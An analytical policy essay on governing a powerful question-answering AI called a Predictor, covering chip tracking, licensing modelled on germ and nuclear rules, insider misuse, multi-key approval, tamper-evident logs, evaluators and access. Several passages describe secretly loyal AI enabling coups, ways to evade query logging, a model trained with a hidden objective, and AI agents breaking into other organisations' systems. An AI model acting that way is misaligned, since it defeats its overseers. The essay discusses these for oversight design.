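The chips that run a model, unlike its weights, are physical objects. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town and are visible in satellite images. An agency could register chips as they leave the factory and inspect the largest sites, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

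Inspectors could also learn something about what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The chips' owner would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it. This would restore a version of the comparison between books and stock.

Counting chips would make it much harder to train a rival Predictor in secret. It would do less to stop someone from running a stolen one, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A single good graphics card can run a model with 10 billion weights. A model 100 times larger needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which could fit in an ordinary server room. So few chips could not serve millions of customers, but they could be enough for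 the few thousand questions that a small group working on a weapon might have.

The amount of computing that matters also keeps falling, whereas 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a job that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 55 of the same chips. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more sites, including many at universities and ordinary businesses.

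### What a custodian could borrow

Limiting storage to a few sites makes even more sense for model weights than for smallpox, since each extra site gives someone another place to copy the file. The custodian should also keep a list of every backup, starting on the first day of training, which is much easier than searching old cold rooms decades later.

A custodian could also approve research projects, as WHO's subcommittee does, and log every question asked under each one. Inspectors could then compare the log with the computers' running hours. If the computers ran for 1,000 hours and the logged questions account for only 940, someone should explain the other 60. Small gaps would still be a problem, as they are with plutonium. If a system answers a million similar questions a day, a 1 percent error in matching hours to questions could hide 10,000 of them.

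Outside inspectors could do these checks if they could also visit sites the custodian had not declared. The Soviet and Iraqi cases show how little inspectors learn when they see only declared sites. But unlike nuclear inspectors, they could not discover a loss in time to act, so the custodian has to prevent copying.

One way to do this is to limit how fast data can leave the building. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits to protect its weights. They would suit a Predictor especially well because each answer is just a number. A connection that carried 1,000 bytes a second could deliver about 100 answers a second, but leaking a 20-gigabyte model through it would take more than seven months. Inspectors could test the connection on each visit and would again have months to notice a theft, unless someone with access to the machines walked out with a disk.

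## Could licensed companies run it?

The companies that train the largest AI models have the staff, chips and money to run a Predictor. A government could let one or more of them run it under a licence, which the government could refuse, attach conditions to or take back. The United States already does this with laboratories that keep deadly germs and companies that run nuclear reactors.

### Licences for dangerous germs

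Since 2002 it has been a crime to possess certain germs and toxins without registering, according to a 2019 report by the U.S. Congress. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run, keeps the list of these agents. The list includes anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin, and officials label the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse as Tier 1. Such a law needs exact wording. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed a ricin case because the criminal statute still cited an outdated regulation, and Congress had to correct the reference.

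A laboratory that wants a listed agent submits an application that names its staff, identifies the rooms it will use and describes the work. Inspectors visit before it may start. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a certificate lasts at most three years and covers one site, specific agents and specific activities. The laboratory needs approval before it changes any of these.

Each laboratory appoints a responsible official, who must be physically present at the site and have authority to act for the laboratory. The official must also ensure that someone inspects every registered room once a year. The FBI checks the records of this official, everyone with access to listed agents, and anyone who owns at least half of a private laboratory or manages its work with those agents. Anyone who could get hold of an agent counts as having access, including a technician with a freezer key. Tier 1 laboratories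 must also keep assessing their staff after hiring them and put at least three security barriers around the agents.

A laboratory with serious problems can agree to a supervised plan to correct them. If it declines, it has 30 days to fix them or risk suspension or revocation. Fines can reach $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization for each violation, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Some settlements have been much smaller. In 2005, a Pennsylvania company paid $15,000 over an allegation that it had held an agent without registering (HHS-OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive*). People barred by law from access, such as those with a serious criminal conviction, face up to ten years in prison for possession (OpenJurist's *18 USC 175b*).

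At the end of 2024, the latest year covered by an annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations, 17 percent of them commercial, and 8,902 people with approved access. That year it carried out 196 inspections, barred 18 people, and suspended or revoked no registrations. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. Eight of the losses were due to record-keeping, and one laboratory found the missing agent. According to the programme, work in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no known illness among the public since 2003.

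### Licences for nuclear reactors

Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954. A company has to show that its plant will be safe before it gets a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975. Under the traditional procedure, it first needs a permit to build. It submits a preliminary design and safety analysis, the Commission's engineers question it, and people living nearby can ask for a hearing. The company later submits the final design and applies for a licence to operate. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both at once, but they must still pass agreed tests before loading fuel.

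The Commission keeps resident inspectors at every plant. They read the logs, watch the control room and can go almost anywhere without notice. The Commission has traditionally reassigned them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

The Atomic Energy Act bars licences for companies that foreigners own, control or dominate, although in 2024 Congress relaxed this for investors from India and from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Operators must also carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available in all. The operators' liability stops there, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage. The cap protects companies from ruin, but the shared cost gives each of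 them a reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

### What would a Predictor licence cover?

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards on the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing body that September. All of them were concerned with general-purpose models. To license a Predictor, the government would have to decide whether a company needs permission to train the model, to hold its weights or to answer certain questions with it.

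A licence for training would work like a construction permit. Regulators usually identify large models by the amount of computing used to train them. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. A Predictor with 10 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²³ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, more than 100 times higher. A training licence with that threshold would not cover the small models Bengio plans to build first, even if one of them were very good at chemistry.

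Requiring permission to hold the weights would cover small models too, if regulators tested what a model could do. The select-agent definition of access fits weights well. It would cover the researchers, the administrators who can reach the files, and the staff of any cloud company that owns the computers. If each certificate covered one site, a company could not copy the Predictor to a second data centre without asking for permission.

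The germ rules also offer a model for licensing questions. Laboratories need separate approval for a few types of experiment, such as making a germ resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. Laboratories made only two such requests in 2024, and the programme approved both. A Predictor might receive that many borderline questions in a second, so the regulator would have to approve whole projects and check samples of the questions later.

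Copying the ownership rules word for word would leave gaps. Neither Microsoft nor the OpenAI Foundation owns half of OpenAI, so the select-agent test would not cover either. The nuclear test would be better because it also covers control or domination of a company. But a strict ban on foreign control could rule out joint ownership of a Predictor by several governments, which might be the safest arrangement.

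The burden of proof is the hardest part of reactor licensing to apply to AI. Reactor engineers can calculate how much pressure a steel vessel will bear and test a sample of the steel. Nobody can compute the two quantities in Bengio's theorem, so no applicant could currently prove that a Predictor is safe in the way his theorem describes. The regulator would have to refuse everyone or accept weaker evidence, such as months of testing by people trying to make the model fail. It could first limit a licence to a few hundred vetted users, then widen it as the evidence improved.

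Insurance would be difficult as well. If five companies each ran one Predictor under the nuclear formula, they would have about $1.3 billion between them to pay claims from an accident. An engineered disease could cost far more, and victims might never be able to prove that a Predictor had helped design it.

Revoking a licence would also be less effective for AI than it is for germs. A laboratory that gives up its registration has to prove that it destroyed its germs or sent them to another registered laboratory, but an AI company could secretly keep a copy of the weights. The regulator could still order data centres to stop running the model for paying customers, which would hurt a business far more than it would hurt a small group with a secret copy.

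### How near does current law come?

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on the most advanced AI models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois' SB 315, signed in July, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the other two states don't require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

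The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally (Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)). The summaries would matter if a company kept a Predictor for its own research and never sold it. Developers must also publish a report before they deploy a new model (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)), but they don't have to wait for a response. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first violation would cost any of them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

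The US government has asked to see AI models before their release. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 whose stated aims include improving security and reducing burdensome regulation of AI, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order sets a 30-day review period, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes as a way to give the government "visibility" into powerful models before the public gets them. A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, which has not become law, would go further by requiring developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model, or pay at least $1 million a day.

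Developers do not need the European Commission's approval before they put a general-purpose model on the European Union market, but the Commission has stronger powers afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order them to withdraw a model and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

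| Measure | Permission before release | Disclosure or audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| June 2026 federal order | A 30-day review, which is less than a licence | Government access to the model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, not enacted | Developers must join federal testing first | Test materials go to the Department of Energy |
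| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can order a model's withdrawal | Documents, incident reports and tests on demand |
| White House accord | No | An outside auditor, by promise only |

China's system is closer to licensing. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the regulator before offering chatbots that could influence public opinion. The regulator also checks that the answers respect "core socialist values". A government that can refuse a licence can use that power to shape what the AI is allowed to tell people.

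Most of these laws might not cover a Predictor. LawZero's promised funding of up to C$300 million is well below the Illinois revenue threshold, even if it all arrived in one year and counted as revenue. The EU's law exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and systems used only for military purposes. The research exemption makes sense for a university's small models, but it might also cover a powerful scientific AI, and the military exemption might cover the people most likely to misuse it.

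### Live anthrax by courier

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that the US Army had supplied as dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where staff grew anthrax, irradiated it to kill it, and sent it to laboratories developing ways to detect it. By July the Defense Department had traced about a decade of suspect shipments to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries, and the count later rose. Nobody fell ill, but tests found live spores in 17 of the 33 batches that Dugway still had.

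Dugway had registered with the programme, and inspectors had visited it. But the rules do not cover dead germs, so once Dugway's staff judged a batch dead, they could ship it without asking anyone. Their tests were too weak to find a few live spores. If a vial contains 20 live spores, for example, a test of 5 percent of the liquid has about a 36 percent chance of finding none.

In January 2017, regulators tightened the rules to fix the gap, but only after a customer had found it. Laboratories must now use a validated method of killing germs and test for survivors, and the responsible official must review the method every year and investigate failures, according to the eCFR.

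An AI company could make the same mistake with a version of the Predictor if it wrongly believed it had removed all the dangerous biology. If the licence did not cover such versions, the company could publish one based on its own tests. Nobody could then recall the weights, whereas Dugway's customers could destroy their vials. The germ rules handle deliberately weakened strains better. A laboratory has to ask the health secretary to exempt a strain and supply the evidence, and the rules apply again if anyone restores its strength. A regulator could treat weakened models the same way, including any that users later retrain.

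The Army's role is also a reason to doubt that licences will restrain governments. Dugway needed a certificate like anyone else, but the rules exempt government agencies from the background check on the organization itself, and they exempt authorized government activity from the criminal ban on possession by barred people. A Predictor licence with similar exemptions would restrict a company more than the defence ministry that wanted to use its model.

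### When the regulator goes easy

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to protect the industry it oversees. In autumn 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year, because they suspected cracks in parts of the reactor vessel's lid. The owner wanted to wait for a planned refuelling in the spring, and the Commission let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

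The Commission's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the Commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. He found that it had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. With the reactor running and earning money, the burden of proof had shifted from the company to the regulator. Resident inspectors at the site had not prevented this. A Predictor that hospitals and drug companies used every day would be similarly hard to switch off on suspicion alone.

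AI companies have already influenced the rules. A draft of the June 2026 order set a 90-day review, which the final order cut to 30 days. Trump delayed signing the order after industry objected, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order. This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, since 30 days may be enough for a useful test and companies can have good reasons to oppose a rule.

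Governments can make capture harder by keeping the regulator separate from any agency that promotes AI, publishing inspection reports, and letting outsiders challenge a licence in court. The regulator also needs steady funding. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 20 of its inspection reports late. APHIS, the agriculture department's half of the programme, blames all but one of the delays on limited operations between 1 October and 12 November, when the federal government was shut down because Congress had not agreed on spending.

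None of these protections stops a president from taking over the regulator. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members, without publicly giving a reason. A president who controlled the regulator could use its licensing power to put pressure on all the companies at once.

### Why a promise is weaker than a licence

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause development of more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped the promise in a new version of its safety policy, effective 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

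A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the less careful ones end up with the strongest models. But the promise mattered most in a close race, and that is when Anthropic now says it might not pause. This weakens the case for trusting a company to hold a Predictor safely because of its published policies.

The episode strengthens the case for licences. A licensed company could not rewrite its own conditions. It would also lose less by pausing, because its domestic rivals would have to meet the same conditions. It could still ask the regulator to relax them, and would probably point to foreign competitors, which a national licence cannot bind. The regulator would then face the same argument that persuaded Anthropic.

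### Does licensing concentrate power?

Bengio warned in 2023 that licences could endanger democracy. If only a few laboratories are allowed to work with the most dangerous AI, the people who control those laboratories could gain far too much power. Large companies can afford lawyers and inspections that would bankrupt a small competitor, so they may welcome a licence that keeps others out.

Licensing does not have to produce a monopoly. The select-agent programme has 230 licence holders, including universities, state laboratories and only about 39 commercial organizations. But its requirements slow newcomers down, and two of the 15 new applications under review in 2024 dated from 2019. With a Predictor, the cost of building the model would probably limit the number of holders more than the paperwork would. A government could issue more licences by letting several organizations run copies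 of one model, although each copy would create another opportunity for theft.

A government could instead license only a few companies and attach conditions that limit their power. It could make them serve all qualified users on equal terms, forbid them to use the Predictor's answers to enter other markets, and bar anyone from controlling two licensed operators. Electricity and telephone companies have long worked under similar duties. These conditions would do a lot to prevent high prices and unfair access, but much less to prevent a government and its licensed company from working together against the public.

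Bengio proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories, which is compatible with licensing because a nonprofit can hold a licence too. He argued against using ordinary companies because an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, and investors would press for the more profitable kind. A company with a licence for a Predictor would therefore have a constant incentive to turn it into an agent. The licence would have to forbid this explicitly, and inspectors would have to check the software around the model as well as the weights.

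## Who would check the custodian?

A licence binds a company, but the company's staff would have much more direct access to the Predictor than any inspector. The same is true of a nonprofit, whose board mostly sees what the staff choose to show it, and of a national laboratory or a treaty body. In each case, a few people could reach both the weights and the computers.

A researcher with that access could ask which drug trials are likely to succeed and then buy shares. A manager could loosen the guardrail for a friend. If an answer about a toxin would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.7, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 would let it through. The custodian's leaders could also discover a flaw in software that banks rely on and tell nobody.

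### How exclusive access turns into power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, gives the fullest account of the worst case. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

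Two of the three dangers they describe involve AI that is openly or secretly loyal to a leader and replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. These apply mainly to agents. The third, exclusive access, applies directly to a Predictor, because this danger requires only that a few people have much better answers than everyone else.

Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow in two stages. First, rising costs leave fewer projects at the frontier, and a government might merge those that remain. Second, access narrows within each project as the AI becomes more dangerous. Managers have good safety reasons to restrict ordinary employees' use of it, but a chief executive can demand unmonitored use, as can a head of state citing national security. A safety rule that exempts these leaders can therefore give them exclusive access. Once AI can do the research itself, the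 project no longer needs the employees who might have noticed how the leaders were using it.

An AI that only answers questions could greatly help someone planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that plotters have to work out who would support the coup. A plotter with a Predictor could ask how likely each senior officer is to obey an illegal order, then reword the order and ask again.

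A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could also remove the safeguards against one. Davidson and colleagues accept this risk, but they think many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy chance came up, so safeguards could prevent most attempts by removing that chance. This is plausible, though they don't estimate how many leaders fit that description. They also note that one side cannot change some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, without the other's consent.

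They want security that is "robust to even the most senior insiders". Ordinary computer security mostly keeps out strangers and junior staff, but they are often worried about the person who can grant exceptions.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. When the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, it concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland.

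*The Anthrax Files* (Rockwood, 2011) reproduces a 1997 receipt that gives Ivins the title of custodian for a one-litre flask of liquid anthrax labelled RMR-1029. Investigators linked the letters to the flask through a set of unusual genetic variants found in both. Court papers said he had sole custody of the spores, according to PBS News Hour's *Justice Department, Unsealed Papers Outline Anthrax Case Against Dead Scientist* (2008). But colleagues could also reach the flask, and another laboratory had received material from it.

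Ivins had passed the Army's vetting. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his history of mental illness should have disqualified him, and that the Army could have found it in his medical records. The laboratory's door records, charted in the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents*, showed that he had worked unusually long hours there at night before the letters went out, but nobody had questioned those hours at the time. The FBI also relied on laboratories to supply samples of their own anthrax for comparison, and investigators came to believe that Ivins had given them a false one.

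The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its laboratory work. Their panel reported in February 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove it, and the panel warned against attaching a statistical probability to the link. It also found the evidence about the disputed sample weaker than the government had claimed. The panel took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had never relied on science alone.

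No jury heard the case, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. Investigators had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government agreed to pay Hatfill a settlement worth $5.8 million, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) later explained why investigators had ruled him out.

If the government was right, a trusted insider used the material he guarded and stayed free for almost seven years; otherwise, the investigators never found the culprit. Either way, the laboratory's records were too poor to show who had taken what from the flask. Copying an answer from a Predictor would leave even less physical evidence than taking spores.

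### Approval by several people

One remedy is to require several people to agree before anyone can use the Predictor without its guardrail or change the threshold. The American armed forces have a similar two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. That rule protects against a rogue officer but not against the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. A custodian would need a rule that also covers its chief executive.

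Suppose five people hold keys, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If any one of them can act alone, the probability of misuse is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

If three must agree, at least three have to be corrupt:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

The rule makes misuse almost 50 times less likely. Now add a 5 percent chance that one government can compel all five key-holders at once. The probability becomes

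0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 = 0.058,

nearly seven times higher, and most of it comes from the government.

Adding key-holders barely reduces the total risk. With nine of them and five approvals required, the risk from independent corruption falls to 0.0009, but the total is still 0.051. Keeping the original five and halving the chance of compulsion lowers the total to 0.033. Choosing key-holders whom no single government can reach, for example by placing them in different countries, therefore reduces the risk more than appointing extra ones.

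A higher threshold also makes a proper request easier to block. The last column below assumes that each key-holder has an independent 20 percent chance of being away or refusing without good reason.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Misuse if corruption is independent | Misuse with a 5% chance of compulsion | Proper request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
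| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.050 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.050 | 0.67 |

Going from three approvals to five would cut the total risk of misuse by less than one percentage point but would block two-thirds of proper requests. People could die if a hospital's urgent question about a new disease were blocked.

Key-holders can share an employer as well as a government. Five who work for the same chief executive can all lose their jobs on the same day. They might also all believe the same false description of a project, and then nobody would need to corrupt them. An approver who received 100 requests a day and spent five minutes on each would need more than eight hours to read them, and would soon start approving them unread. The rule is therefore better suited to rare decisions, like changing the guardrail, than to everyday questions.

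### Records that operators cannot alter

The Predictor's software could record every question, who asked it, the answer and the threshold in force at the time. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, to make tampering visible. If someone changed entry 500, its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in entry 501.

A computer could recalculate the fingerprints of the 9,500 later entries in seconds, so the fingerprints protect the record only if other people hold copies. If the software sent the latest fingerprint to three outside bodies every hour, an operator could rewrite at most the past hour's entries without being caught.

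The easiest way to evade logging is to put the question to a copy of the model on a computer that keeps no record. The official machine's log would still be complete and show nothing wrong. Someone can also lie about the purpose of a question, or split a project into many questions that each seem harmless. Davidson and colleagues want reviewers to look for patterns over time, using information about each user's job, because misuse may not be visible in a single session. But they concede that later review helps mainly when an abuser needs many answers, so it may not catch a banker who asks only whether one merger will go through.

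People also have to read the records. The door records at Ivins's laboratory were accurate, but they only helped investigators reconstruct his movements years later. Custodians have reason to avoid detailed logs, since a court could demand them as evidence. The logs would also contain dangerous answers, so the people who read them would need careful vetting.

### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can compare the records with what the staff are doing. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an institute to develop this kind of auditing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI's founding framework sets out four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep access.

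Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. The teams with the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. An auditor would similarly need the training data to check whether somebody had rigged a Predictor.

AI companies began to offer deeper access in autumn 2026, after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work there with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

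Anthropic and OpenAI then argued with evaluators about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

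Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require them to remove information in a few preset categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)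 reports. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Anthropic chose METR, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
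- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access", including source code and training data for assessors who need them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve team members and choose which staff they talk to. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He adds that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

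That omission matters most for a Predictor's custodian, because most of these assessors look for misbehaviour by models rather than by people. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to checking people, since METR may report on the company's practices. But Anthropic withholds customer data, among other things. If a Predictor's custodian did the same, evaluators might be unable to tell that a favoured customer was getting answers the guardrail should have blocked.

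Evaluators can also run out of time. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, Mother Jones reports, and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people. No law yet requires companies to give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators depend on the companies they assess. An evaluator who expects another contract has a reason to soften criticism.

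### An inspector general

An inspector general is a permanent investigator inside an organization, with legal power to demand documents. Congress created these posts across much of the US government in 1978. Inspectors general report to both Congress and the head of their agency, who usually cannot stop an investigation. An inspector general for a Predictor could interview any employee and take logs directly from the machines, without waiting for the custodian to hand over a sample.

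An inspector's weak point is that they can be dismissed. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. A custodian's charter could give the inspector a fixed term and a separate budget, and allow only a court or several governments acting jointly to dismiss them. Even then, inspectors often investigate only after the damage is done, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general did at Davis-Besse.

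### Protected whistleblowing

Auditors and inspectors may not know where to look, but an employee who has seen a strange request can tell them. Davidson and colleagues want secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation in case the other checks fail. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. A technician who noticed an unlogged query might have less protection.

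Employees also need to trust the protection. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but an employee deciding whether to report something would notice the dismissals either way.

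Apollo's agreement with OpenAI could also keep a warning private. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can reasonably want protection from false rumours, but the rule also gives it some control over whether the claims it least wants published come out.

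Whistleblowing also depends on witnesses. A secret weapons programme has traditionally needed many scientists, any of whom might object. A Predictor could do part of their work, so a plotter might need only three or four loyal people.

### Equal access for a rival

The last check is to give another body the same Predictor. For instance, a legislature might give the opposition its own access. If a government used the Predictor to find weaknesses in election law, the opposition could ask about the same weaknesses and propose ways to fix them.

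Davidson and colleagues would vary access by subject. They want strategic advice shared widely. Where public release would be too risky, it would still go to auditors, all political parties and even foreign governments. Defenders of critical computer systems would get hacking abilities first. Several government bodies would oversee military abilities, but few people could use them. Giving a rival full access to weapons knowledge would add another group that could misuse it.

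A rival with formally equal access to the AI may still be unable to check the custodian. The custodian might keep the newest version for itself, or have enough computers to ask a million questions while its rival asks a thousand. Even with the same model and computers, a rival that does not know what the custodian is planning may never think to ask the right question, so it would need to read the custodian's query records as well as ask its own questions.

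## Who should be allowed to ask it questions?

Most of those who want answers from a Predictor will be outsiders, such as a hospital facing an unfamiliar disease or a ministry planning for floods. Somebody has to decide which of them may ask questions, and in what order.

### Why access to software is scarce

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running one uses chips and electricity. The guardrail adds two extra queries to each question, which roughly triples the computing required. A data centre that could answer 3 million questions a day without the guardrail could answer only about a million with it.

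Screening also takes people. If software cleared 99 percent of a million daily questions and a person spent five minutes on each of the remaining 10,000, the custodian would need more than 100 full-time reviewers.

More money would ease both shortages, but it would not help when the custodian has enough chips and restricts access because it fears what people might do, as AI companies did with their best hacking models in 2026.

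### Telescopes and supercomputers

Astronomers have shared the Hubble Space Telescope since 1990. The Space Telescope Science Institute invites proposals from anywhere in the world about once a year, and astronomers usually ask for several times more observing time than is available. Panels of outside astronomers rank the proposals. The institute's director makes the final decisions and can reserve up to a tenth of the time for urgent or unexpected events.

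The institute reviewed 11 rounds of awards and found that in every round, proposals led by men had succeeded more often than those led by women. In 2018 it stopped telling reviewers who had written the proposals. Panels now rank the science before they read about the team. They may use that information to reject people who could not do the work, but not to move anyone up.

In the first anonymous round of Hubble proposals, 12 of 138 led by women won telescope time (8.7 percent), as did 28 of 351 led by men (8.0 percent). One fewer success among the women would have erased the difference, so that round is weak evidence on its own. Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk (2020) studied more than 15,000 Hubble applications and found that male reviewers rated women's proposals lower than men's when they could see the names. They called the results of anonymous review promising, though only one of the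 16 rounds they studied was fully anonymous.

A Predictor's custodian could not keep applicants anonymous throughout, because someone has to check whether an applicant is a weapons dealer. It could still follow the same order as the Hubble telescope's proposal reviews, with scientists ranking the projects without seeing names and security staff vetting the winners afterwards.

The US Department of Energy gives out about 60 percent of the time on its fastest open-science supercomputers through INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers worldwide. Outside scientists judge the research, and laboratory staff check that the applicants' software can make good use of the machine. Winners who publish their results pay nothing. The department and the laboratory directors give out the rest, partly for the department's own priorities. This is a useful compromise for a custodian with government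 funders, because a ministry with its own fixed share has less reason to interfere in the competition.

Both systems favour people who already have good colleagues, earlier results and time to write proposals, and the best scientists in a poor country may have none of these.

### Flu samples in exchange for vaccines

Early in 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it feared that Indonesians wouldn't be able to afford the vaccine. Indonesia could bargain because vaccine makers needed the samples.

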